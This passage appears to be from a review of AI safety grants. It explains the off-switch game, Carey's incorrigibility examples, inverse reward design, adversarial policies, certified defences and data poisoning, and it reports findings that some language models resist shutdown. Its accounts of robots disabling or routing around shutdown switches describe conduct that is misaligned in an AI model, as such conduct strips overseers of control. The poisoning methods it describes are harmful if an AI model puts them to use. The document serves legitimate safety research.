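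When two players in such a game hold private information, finding the best joint strategy can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Here only θ is private, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could turn the game into a problem with a single decision-maker. The robot has to remember only the current state and its current beliefs about θ, not the whole history. The number of possible actions in the single-player problem still grew exponentially with the number of reward parameters. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed that exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Its method also works for some humans who are not perfectly rational.

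The 2016 paper lists the new centre, the Future of Life Institute and two military research programmes in its acknowledgements, but not Open Philanthropy. The paper's early date is a stronger reason than this omission not to credit the grant with the idea.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) was an output of the grant. Its acknowledgements thank both the centre and Open Philanthropy, which had made no other grant to any of the four authors at the time. It asks when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. A robot with a fixed goal generally has a reason to disable the switch, even if it has no survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off (in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead").

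In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot is unsure of it. The robot can take the action at once, which bypasses the switch and yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. For every possible U, this larger number is at least U and at least 0. Its average must therefore be at least the average of U and at least 0:

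E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can expect if it decides alone. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, because the human's choice reveals whether the action is good before anyone takes it.

For example, suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 on average, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

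The result changes if the human makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever U is. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e. This exceeds 0.2, the value of bypassing her, only if e is below 0.4.

The 40% limit is also the chance that the robot's own best guess is wrong. If the robot were 99% sure the action was good, it would defer only to a human who erred less than 1% of the time. If it were certain, any chance of human error would give it a reason to disable the switch. So the robot defers when it expects the human to judge better than it can. A wrongly confident robot will therefore stop deferring when a human most needs to intervene.

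Sometimes a robot should ignore its passenger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. They model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake by letting her approve an action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means a less reliable human. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

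Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's approval follows U. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random, as a lightning strike might.

A designer who exaggerates the robot's uncertainty to make it more deferential also makes it less useful, because the robot cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. In the paper's simulations, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions available, which suggests that deference would be harder to maintain in systems with more options.

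*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) then solved the game without assuming a bell curve or one particular pattern of human error. The robot's choice depends on five statistics that summarise its beliefs and the human's mistakes. The theory was now more general, but it kept a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already pointed out. In their game, the human is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could disable the switch, learn U in some other way and then decide, it would also get 0.6 in the example above, the same as if it waited for a perfect human and more than if it waited for one who ever makes mistakes.

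### Carey's objection

A more basic objection is that the robot's designers may have made a mistake in the part of the program that is supposed to make it defer. Carey (2017) tested the idea in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which MIRI funded, using a variant of the game with a programming error. Researchers in the field call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

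In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and can tell the robot what to do. In 90% of cases, the robot's program contains the right formula. In the other 10%, someone has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot computes 2 + 52θ.

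The faulty robot estimates that the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes that route whatever it believes about θ. An order to shut down would normally be useful evidence, but here it is evidence only about θ, so it can't change the decision. There is a 5% chance that the formula is wrong and θ is 1, in which case the human loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, while the most anyone can gain is 2. The human would do better not to use the robot at all, and adding an off switch that the robot can ignore does not help.

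Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey the shutdown order. The human can now ask for the safe route and shut the robot down if it takes the other one, for an average value of 0.9. But if there is a way around the place where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it and the losses return. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes a working robot shut down as well, so it is worth nothing. Another repair gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. In Carey's version, this works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

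Defenders of the off-switch result can reply that it does not cover Carey's robot. The theorem applies to a robot with correct beliefs about what it does not know, and this one is certain of a wrong formula. They would make the robot uncertain about the formula too. Carey accepted that the theorem holds under its assumptions, but argued that no practical system can reason about every possible world and every possible set of values. Its designers would have to use shortcuts, any of which could contain an error, and an off switch is most needed when there is an error of this kind.

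Carey also examined a partial safeguard that Smitha Milli and other Berkeley researchers had proposed. The robot obeys every order for a fixed period while checking whether its model of the human predicts those orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying permanently. This catches some errors, but not when the robot's program records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot will then predict the human's orders perfectly, pass its own check and carry out the bad action indefinitely.

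Carey's preferred solution was a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if much of the rest of the program was wrong. Such a module is more believable than a flawless account of human values. But Carey's examples show that it is not enough if the rest of the system has a reason to avoid it. The robot also needs an incentive to keep the module working, which uncertainty about its goal could provide. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a combined system within the cooperative game, but did not build one.

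### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), another paper from the centre that acknowledges Open Philanthropy, deals with one common source of error, a reward function that leaves something out. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours dirt over grass, and she doesn't think about lava. If the robot meets lava, the reward function gives the lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it.

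Their solution is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. She chose it because it produced good behaviour in the places she had in mind, so it is informative about those places and much less so about others. In the mathematics, a reward is a list of weights, one for each feature of the world, such as the amount of grass on a path. Let v be the weights she wrote down and w a possible set of weights that she truly wants. Let F(v) be the average features of the paths a robot takes in the training environment when it follows v. Then

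P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·F(v)) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is how likely w seemed beforehand, and w·F(v) is how well the robot's training behaviour would satisfy a designer who wanted w. The number β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up exp(β w·F(u)) over every reward u she could have written, so a w that would make all behaviour look good isn't judged more likely for that reason.

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry of F is zero for every reward she could have written. Two versions of w that differ only on lava therefore get the same exponential and the same Z. The robot learns from her reward how she values grass and dirt, but its probability distribution over the value of lava stays exactly the same, so it retains its original uncertainty about lava.

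The robot still has to act under that uncertainty. Suppose it considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. The average is 0, so a robot planning with the average would treat lava as harmless and might take a shortcut across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot draw a sample of possible rewards and choose the path with the best worst-case result, so it goes around the lava if the sample includes −10.

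They tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easier tests, the robot could recognise each kind of terrain directly. One of these tests also had a trap. Two sensors agreed during training, but in the test one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that took the written reward literally often went into the lava or the trap, while the new method reliably avoided both. The team had chosen its planning method by comparing several options on these same two kinds of problem, so the results may slightly overstate how well the new method works.

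In the harder tests, the robot received 50 raw numbers for each square and had no label for lava. The new method did about as well as before when the designer's reward was a simple weighted sum of those numbers. The new method and the literal robot both did worse when a program first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target and the reward used the result. The literal robot did worse because the program sometimes classified lava as the target. The new method had to find a weighted sum that explained the robot's training behaviour, and the sorting made that harder.

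This only partly answers Carey. The robot can recover from a missing item in the reward, but only if the true reward, or something close to it, is among the possibilities it considers. If the designer described terrain by its colour values, perhaps no weighted sum of those values would express what she wanted. A cautious robot also avoids every novelty, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They expected the robot to eventually use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions, and in 2018 researchers at the centre built a version that did. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) also made the designer's job easier, by letting her write a separate reward for each of several environments. The method treats each one as evidence about a single reward that fits them all.

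### Cooking with people and losing to strange opponents

All these methods need a model of how people behave. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), by Carroll and colleagues, examined how useful such a model is in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a shared kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for a timer to reach 20, fetch a dish and serve the soup. They get in each other's way because they cannot stand in the same place. The researchers built five kitchens that required different amounts of coordination, according to *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023).

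Programs often learn games by playing against copies of themselves. This works well in a two-player contest, where a strategy that can withstand the best possible opponent is also safe against a weaker one. It works less well for teamwork, because a program that has only played a cooking game with its own copy comes to depend on its partner standing in certain places and doing certain jobs, which a person may not do. Carroll and colleagues found that a program trained with a model of human play, learned from recorded games, coordinated better than one trained only with itself.

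Later work showed that cooperating well requires accounting for a partner's preferences as well as predicting their movements. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomatoes to the game and considered a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. One leading program acted as if its partner cared only about the official score and put onions into the person's tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. The game has remained a standard test. In the human study for *CooT* (2025), each participant cooked with seven different programs in each of three kitchens.

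*Adversarial Policies* (2019), by Gleave and colleagues, concerned opponents instead of partners. Most earlier attacks on game-playing programs altered the program's input directly, as an adversarial example alters a photograph. Gleave and colleagues limited the attacker to what another player could do. They trained it in contests between simulated robots, against a victim program that was no longer learning, and it learned to win without becoming good at the game. Its strange movements put the victim in situations unlike those it had trained on, and the victim fell over or went off course. The victims' good record against ordinary opponents therefore had not shown that they were reliable.

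### *Human Compatible*

In October 2019 Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers about the risks of advanced AI and the centre's approach to them. Founders Pledge summarises that approach as building a machine whose only aim is to help people get the future they prefer, but which is uncertain what they prefer and learns about it from what they do. Russell contrasts this with the standard model of AI, in which a designer supplies a complete goal and the machine pursues it.

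Open Philanthropy gave $17,000 to a publicity firm, Press Shop, to promote the book. The Financial Times and the Guardian listed it among the best books of the year, and Russell discussed it with the BBC, the Economist and others. The book received a great deal of attention for such a small grant, though Russell, as a well-known textbook author, would have received some of that attention anyway.

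Public arguments for the centre sometimes overstated its research. Founders Pledge credits it with a proof that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning leads to "provably beneficial AI systems that are necessarily deferential to humans". The 2016 papers do not prove this. They show that a robot in a simplified game will defer if its beliefs are sound, the human is reliable enough and the robot cannot learn elsewhere what it would learn from the human. Founders Pledge also based its recommendation partly on research by Open Philanthropy's staff, so the recommendation is not an independent judgement of the grant.

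### The off switch in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the off-switch game, often to find out when deference fails. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. Suppose a robot has received a flood warning that its owner has not, and plans a detour that looks pointless to her. If it waits for approval, she will stop it. Even a robot with exactly her goals may serve them better by not asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that this matters most when a system is more capable than the people overseeing it, the case that originally worried Russell and Open Philanthropy.

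The robot also has to interpret what people do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what someone wants and how rational they are. A person who keeps eating cake may love cake or may be failing to stick to a diet, and a robot needs a prior assumption to tell the difference. With the wrong assumption, it may treat a sensible order to shut down as a mistake.

Several newer proposals do not rely on uncertainty about human preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent a small set of separate goals, ranked so that success at its ordinary task can never make up for resisting shutdown, and proves that this makes the agent corrigible in a version of the game with private information. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts whatever goal a designer has chosen into one that accepts later changes. These methods are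 closer to what Carey wanted, because the agent does not have to be right about human values to accept correction. They still depend on somebody building the ranking or the converted goal into the system correctly.

Others have kept Russell's approach. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* games are now usually called "assistance games", and *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents a way to solve much larger ones. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of such a game, in which the robot can block its own shutdown or cause it. Many definitions forbid an agent from causing its own shutdown, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this rule, since an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to turn it off.

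Researchers can now observe AI systems resisting shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning any record of an AI agent's work into a shutdown test, cites a 2026 paper by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, who found that some leading language models resist shutdown when they have not finished a task. This resembles the coffee-fetching robot of 2016. But developers do not build language models with an explicit probability for each possible value of U, so the theorem does not directly explain why these models resist or how to stop them.

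## Percy Liang's group at Stanford, 2017 to 2021

Open Philanthropy's $1,337,600 supported AI safety research in Percy Liang's existing machine learning lab at Stanford from July 2017 to July 2021. The group mostly studied whether a trained model still gives the right answer when someone tampers with its inputs or when the data changes. This is easier to measure than how a machine should treat its own goals, which Russell's centre studied.

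Liang had proposed to work on some of the following topics: robustness to attack, verified software, models that know what they do not know, and goals given in ordinary language. He thought experiments could confirm progress on these topics. He also thought the general principles behind that progress were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though this would be much harder to check.

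Open Philanthropy attributed its disagreements with Liang to different intuitions. It did not say publicly which problems the disagreements were about, or which line of research Liang had persuaded Dewey to take seriously. It was optimistic about renewing the grant, and thought that if it didn't, the most likely reason would be that Liang had decided alignment research did not suit him or his students.

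### Why defences against adversarial examples kept failing

The group wrote more papers on robustness to attack than on any other topic. In the usual version of the problem, an attacker may change each pixel of an image by at most ε, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A person barely notices the change, but an ordinary image classifier's accuracy can fall almost to zero.

Before 2018, researchers would typically propose a defence and show that it stopped the known attacks, and then a new attack would defeat it. One defence lasted five days, and a single team defeated seven of the defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018.

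*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) explained why this kept happening. An attack succeeds if it raises the network's score for a wrong answer above its score for the right one. Finding the most damaging change to an input is too slow for all but small networks, so researchers trained their networks against a particular attack. But the damage from one attack is only a lower bound on the damage from the best attack. A network can therefore do well in this kind of training because that particular attack works badly on it, even if other attacks would still succeed.

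One popular attack, for example, treats f as a straight line near the image and estimates that the attacker can raise it to

f(x) + ε‖∇f(x)‖₁

where ‖∇f(x)‖₁ adds up how steeply f changes with each pixel. Training can flatten f at exactly the training images and leave it sharply curved right beside them. The estimate then looks safe, but an attack that takes several small steps finds the curve.

### How a certificate works

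Raghunathan and colleagues used an upper bound instead. If f is nowhere steeper than some limit within the attacker's reach, no change can raise it by more than ε times that limit:

f(x̃) ≤ f(x) + ε max ‖∇f(x′)‖₁

Here x̃ is any altered image the attacker could make, and the maximum covers every image x′ within reach. Suppose f is −0.5 at the original image, ε is 0.1 and the steepness never exceeds 4. The attacker can add at most 0.4 to f, so f stays below zero and the answer stays correct. If the limit on steepness were 6, the bound on f would be +0.1, and this method could not prove the network safe, though it might still be.

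The next problem is to find the maximum steepness. In a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = v·σ(Wx). The matrix W combines the pixels into inputs for the hidden units, σ transforms each of these inputs, and v weights the results. For common choices of σ, its slope always lies between 0 and 1. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore let the slopes take any values in that range, including combinations that no real image could produce. This gives a larger but simpler bound:

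f(x) + ε max tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s

Each entry of s, from 0 to 1, is the slope at one hidden unit, and each entry of t, from −1 to 1, is the direction in which the attacker pushes one pixel.

Even this maximum is hard to compute, because the best choice for each pixel depends on the choices for all the hidden units. But the expression depends only on products of pairs of unknowns, which fit into a matrix, P. A matrix built from one real set of choices has a special form. Raghunathan and colleagues dropped that requirement and kept two weaker ones: P must be positive semidefinite (uᵀPu is never negative, for any vector u), and no diagonal entry may exceed 1. The search now covers every real possibility and many impossible ones, so its maximum is at least as high as the original one. The new problem is also convex, so a computer can find its maximum without getting stuck on a false peak.

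If the final bound is below zero for every wrong answer, no attack within the limit can succeed on that image, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee is called a certificate.

The bound was too high to be useful on networks trained in the usual ways, so Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network to keep it low. This is safer than training against an attack, because an inaccurate upper bound makes a network look worse than it is, and training therefore avoids versions of the network for which the bound is inaccurate. They used a mathematical rewriting of the problem, called its dual, to get a valid bound at every step without solving the whole problem again.

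They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a network with 500 hidden units. The network misclassified 4.2% of the unaltered test digits. With ε at 0.1, a strong known attack raised the error rate to 16%, and the certificates guaranteed that no attack could raise it above 35%. The guarantee covers only those test digits, because each certificate applies to one image.

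Zico Kolter and Eric Wong independently developed a similar method based on linear programs, a simpler kind of convex problem. They certified at most 26% error for a network of the same size and 5.7% for a deeper one. So certified training would have arrived at about the same time without Liang's group. The version of *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* posted in January 2018 has no acknowledgements, but its topic, date and authors make it at least a probable output of the grant.

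### A tighter bound

The follow-up, by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, is an acknowledged output. It covers networks of any depth whose hidden units compute z = max(x, 0), the most common type. That rule is equivalent to three simpler ones:

z ≥ x,  z ≥ 0,  z(z − x) = 0

The last rule makes z equal to either 0 or x, and the other two make it the larger of them. Because these rules contain only single unknowns and products of two unknowns, the same matrix method works on every layer.

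The new bound also treats hidden units together. The linear method bounds each unit separately, so it may allow two units to reach their highest values at once even when no input could cause that. The table gives the error of three networks on 1,000 test digits, with ε again at 0.1. The attack figures are lower bounds on the worst-case error, and the others are upper bounds.

| How the network was trained | Error under a known attack | New bound | Linear bound | Earlier bound from the group |
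|---|---|---|---|---|
| To lower the group's earlier bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| To lower the linear bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Against a known attack (four layers) | 9% | 18% | 100% | – |

The first network had not changed since the earlier paper, but its guaranteed maximum error fell from 35% to 20%. Much of the earlier gap had therefore come from the method of proof. The third network matters more because nobody had trained it with a certificate in mind. The older methods gave no useful guarantee for it, while the new one showed that at least 82% of the digits were safe.

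The method took about 25 minutes of computing per digit, and ordinary solvers could not handle the larger networks that did best on images. Raghunathan and colleagues also conceded that many successful attacks make changes that people can see, or reword a text while keeping its meaning. Nobody had a good mathematical description of such changes, so nobody could write a certificate against them.

### Corrupted training data

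An attacker can also corrupt the data a model learns from, for instance by opening user accounts and posting false reviews. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang tried to find the most damage such an attack could do when the defender deletes suspicious examples and trains a simple classifier on the rest.

The attacker may add corrupted examples equal to a fraction ε of the clean data. For any fixed model, the attacker does best by putting all of them at the single worst point that the defender's filter allows. The worst-case loss is therefore at most about

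min over θ of [ L(θ) + ε max ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, L(θ) is its average loss on clean data, and the maximum covers every example (x, y) that passes the filter. To compute this, the method alternates between finding the worst example for the current model and adjusting the model to cope with it. The examples it finds along the way form an actual attack, so a researcher gets both a ceiling on the damage and an attack that often comes close to it. The ceiling is approximate. It assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter deletes little useful clean data.

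Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, a filter based on the true centre of each class. In telling the digit 1 from 7, or dogs from fish, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% corrupted data. The certified upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%. Film reviews were much easier to attack. Adding 3% corrupted reviews raised the error from 12% to 23%, because the reviews had tens of thousands of word features, many of them irrelevant, which let the attacker create harmful reviews that still passed the filter.

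A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain the attack. When the centres were estimated this way, corrupting 30% of the data raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%. The corrupted examples moved the estimated centre, which turned the filter and let more of them in. With 5% or less of the data corrupted, the digits and the animal photographs remained safe. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses (2018)* later reported further attacks on data-cleaning filters.

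The 2017 method needs a clean dataset to start from, so it is a tool for designing defences. Its ceiling also does not hold for neural networks, whose training can get stuck in a poor solution. Steinhardt and colleagues thank both the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, but they posted the paper in June 2017, a month before the main grant began, so that grant can have paid for little of the original work.

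### More images without labels

Training a robust model generally takes much more data than training an accurate one. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the extra data doesn't need labels. A robust model mainly has to give the same answer for an image and for slightly altered copies of it, and researchers can train for that without knowing the right answer.

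Their method trains an ordinary classifier on labelled images, uses it to guess labels for a much larger unlabelled set, and then trains a new model on both sets to resist attack. They added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The new model classified 62.5% of the photographs correctly under the strongest attack they tried, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. The best comparable earlier model classified 55.4% correctly under the same attack. On photographs of house numbers, unlabelled data raised accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 86.0%, and using the true labels would have added only another 0.4 points.

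The improved model still misclassified more than a third of the CIFAR-10 photographs under attack. Carmon and colleagues named three other teams that had independently studied using unlabelled data to improve robustness. One of those teams wrote *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness? (2019)*, which reported a 4% improvement over the previous best result on CIFAR-10. The field would almost certainly have learned in 2019 that unlabelled data helps, even without the grant, although Carmon and colleagues also showed gains in certified robustness. They credit Open Philanthropy's award with supporting Liang.

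### Verified software

The second topic is bugs in machine learning software, which are hard to notice because a program with a mathematical mistake may still learn, only less well, and its developers may blame noisy data. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, describe a method in which developers write the program inside a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The developers also state a theorem that defines what it means for the program to be correct. If the program contains an error, the proof fails and shows where the error is.

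Selsam and colleagues used this method to build Certigrad, a system for training models that involve random sampling. Certigrad uses random samples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model. They proved that these estimates are correct on average. A model they trained with Certigrad performed about as well as the same model trained with TensorFlow, Google's widely used software.

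Certigrad showed that verified training software was practical, at least for one system. Its proof does not address objective misspecification, because software can compute gradients correctly while training toward a bad goal. The paper appeared in June 2017, before the main grant, so it is better evidence of why Liang proposed the topic than of what the grant produced. None of the group's acknowledged papers described here continues the work, so the topic seems to have produced little under the grant.

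### Models that know what they do not know

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. If it gives 1,000 patients a 10% chance of cancer, about 100 of them should have it. The calibration error of a model f is

CE(f) = √E[(f(X) − E[Y | f(X)])²]

where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This is the typical gap between the probability the model gives and the true frequency among cases with that probability.

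The probabilities that neural networks output usually need correcting, and the common methods pass them through a smooth curve fitted to some extra data. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) found that these methods are less accurate than researchers had reported. Researchers had sorted predictions into bins, such as 60% to 80%, and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share that came true, which can hide errors. Suppose half the predictions in that bin are 60% and come true 80% of the time, while the other half are 80% and come true 60% of the time. Both averages are 70%, so the measured error is zero, although every prediction is off by 20 points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the usual 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

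With a smooth curve, the model can give infinitely many different probabilities, so no finite number of bins can measure its true error. Kumar and colleagues therefore fitted the curve first, divided its outputs into B bins and replaced each output with the average for its bin. The model could then give only B different probabilities, so its error was measurable. An older method also used bins but averaged the actual outcomes in each one, which are noisier than the curve's values. To reach an error of ε, the older method needs on the order of B/ε² examples, while the new one needs about B + 1/ε². With 100 bins and a target of 0.05, that is 40,000 examples versus 500, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 examples and 100 bins, the new method's error was 35% lower.

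This is an acknowledged output, and the most direct result on any of the four topics. But the guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the examples used for the correction. Kumar and colleagues left open how to keep a model calibrated when the data changes and the new data has no labels. That case matters more for safety, because reliable confidence estimates are most needed in situations a system's designers did not foresee.

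### Training for the worst-off group

The group also began studying distribution shift, which was not on Liang's list but was part of what Dewey meant by reliability. The grant's loose terms made it easy to add this topic.

A model can score well on average by learning a shortcut that fails for some cases. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built an example by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A model that relies on the background will get most of the images right and fail on those 56.

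Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Sagawa and colleagues divided the examples into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

min over θ of max over groups g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

In practice, the training algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high.

At first the new objective barely helped on two of the three tasks. Large neural networks can memorise their training data, so the loss in every group fell almost to zero, leaving little to improve. When the task was to identify celebrities' hair colour, accuracy for the worst group was 41.1% with or without the new objective. It worked once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from memorising, either by penalising large weights or by ending training early. They also compared it with reweighting, which counts rare groups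 more heavily.

| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group training | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, reweighting | Worst group, group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Blond or dark hair | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

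Group training raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4. Reweighting did nearly as well on the images but made results worse on the sentences. Group training requires someone to know the shortcut in advance and label the training data accordingly, so it protects only against mistakes the designers have already thought of. Open Philanthropy funded this work, and the Toyota Research Institute contributed.

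### WILDS

Most tests of distribution shift used artificial changes, such as recoloured digits or cartoons in place of photographs. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in which the change arises naturally. In one, a model is trained to spot tumours in tissue from some hospitals and tested on tissue from another. Others cover wildlife photographs from new cameras, satellite images from later years, and online comments about different groups of people.

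Each example carries a label for its domain, such as the hospital or camera it came from. Some datasets test a model on domains that were not in its training data. Others test it on domains it has already seen and score it on the one where it does worst. A model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. On all ten datasets, models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse after the shift, and existing methods for handling such shifts did not close the gap.

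Koh and colleagues chose the datasets in WILDS partly because performance dropped on them, and left out several where it did not. WILDS can therefore show whether a new method helps with a damaging shift, but not how often shifts are damaging. It also requires data from several labelled domains, because they reasoned that no model can cope with arbitrary change.

The project's 23 authors included many from outside Liang's lab, among them specialists in medicine, ecology and agriculture, and Sergey Levine, who had his own Open Philanthropy grant at Berkeley. The project was probably an output of Liang's grant, since it appeared in the grant's fourth year and extended the work on worst-off groups.

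### Goals in ordinary language

The fourth topic, how people tell a system what they want, was the closest to alignment. It was also close to Liang's specialty, natural language processing. None of the acknowledged papers described here addresses it. Some of them use text, but only as material for a model to classify. The group may have done such work with other funding.

### Who paid for the students

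Five of these papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, but nearly all the students who wrote them also had fellowships. Steinhardt had two, from the Hertz Foundation and the National Science Foundation. Sagawa and Carmon had fellowships from Stanford, Koh had one from Facebook, and Raghunathan had one from Google and one from Open Philanthropy's programme for doctoral students. So they might have done the same work without the grant.

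Open Philanthropy did not name the two advisors who reviewed Liang's proposal, so outsiders cannot tell whether Steinhardt was one of them. Steinhardt's three papers and his own later grant are weak evidence that the money brought new people into the field. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for Liang in 2021.

### Does robustness research reduce catastrophic risk?

The best argument for Liang's view starts from the warning by Amodei and colleagues that an agent may find the errors in a learned reward function on its own. High average accuracy then offers little protection, because an agent searching for high scores will tend toward the inputs where the function is wrong. Researchers would need a guarantee that covers every input the system could find, which is what a certificate provides.

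Sceptics can reply that small changes to images are remote from this danger, because a system looking for high rewards has no reason to keep its changes below 0.1 per pixel and may create situations unlike anything in the training data. Errors are also easy to define for images, since a handwritten 7 is still a 7 after a slight change. Nobody has a comparable rule for whether a complicated plan is harmful, and without one there is nothing to certify. Sceptics can also object that the research was not neglected. Kolter and Wong, and three other teams working on unlabelled data, pursued the same questions at the same time, so money from an AI safety funder probably made less difference here than it would have on a less popular problem.

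Liang expected general principles to carry over to advanced AI, and his group's results are a modest test of this. The techniques often failed to carry over even between small experiments. The first certificates proved almost nothing about networks trained in another way, the filter that protected digits did not protect film reviews, and reweighting worked on images but not on sentences. Koh and colleagues cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image collection but less robust on real satellite images. Such techniques seem unlikely to work unchanged on far more capable systems.

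The warnings carried over better. In one experiment after another, systems had serious weaknesses despite reassuring measurements, such as success against known attacks, a high average score or a low calibration error. These lessons don't depend on images or on small networks, and they are the strongest support for Liang's claim. But they are about how to test a system, and they don't make its goals safer.

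Liang had also hoped to clarify how reliability research relates to risks from advanced AI, but the papers did little of this. Raghunathan and colleagues suggested certificates for self-driving cars, air traffic control and internet routing, and Sagawa and colleagues wrote about fairness and medicine. These applications probably made the work easier for other machine learning researchers to accept, but they gave those researchers no particular reason to think about catastrophe.

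Language models have made the problem of definition harder, because text has no natural equivalent of a small change to every pixel. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In 2025 and 2026, developers still tested language models largely by attacking them, which gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Distribution shift is also harder to study in these models, because outsiders rarely know what text a model was trained on and so cannot easily tell which tasks are new to it. Researchers are still working on how to measure calibration, as in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration (2025)*, which cites Kumar and colleagues.

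## Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal and its McGill partners, 2017 to 2020

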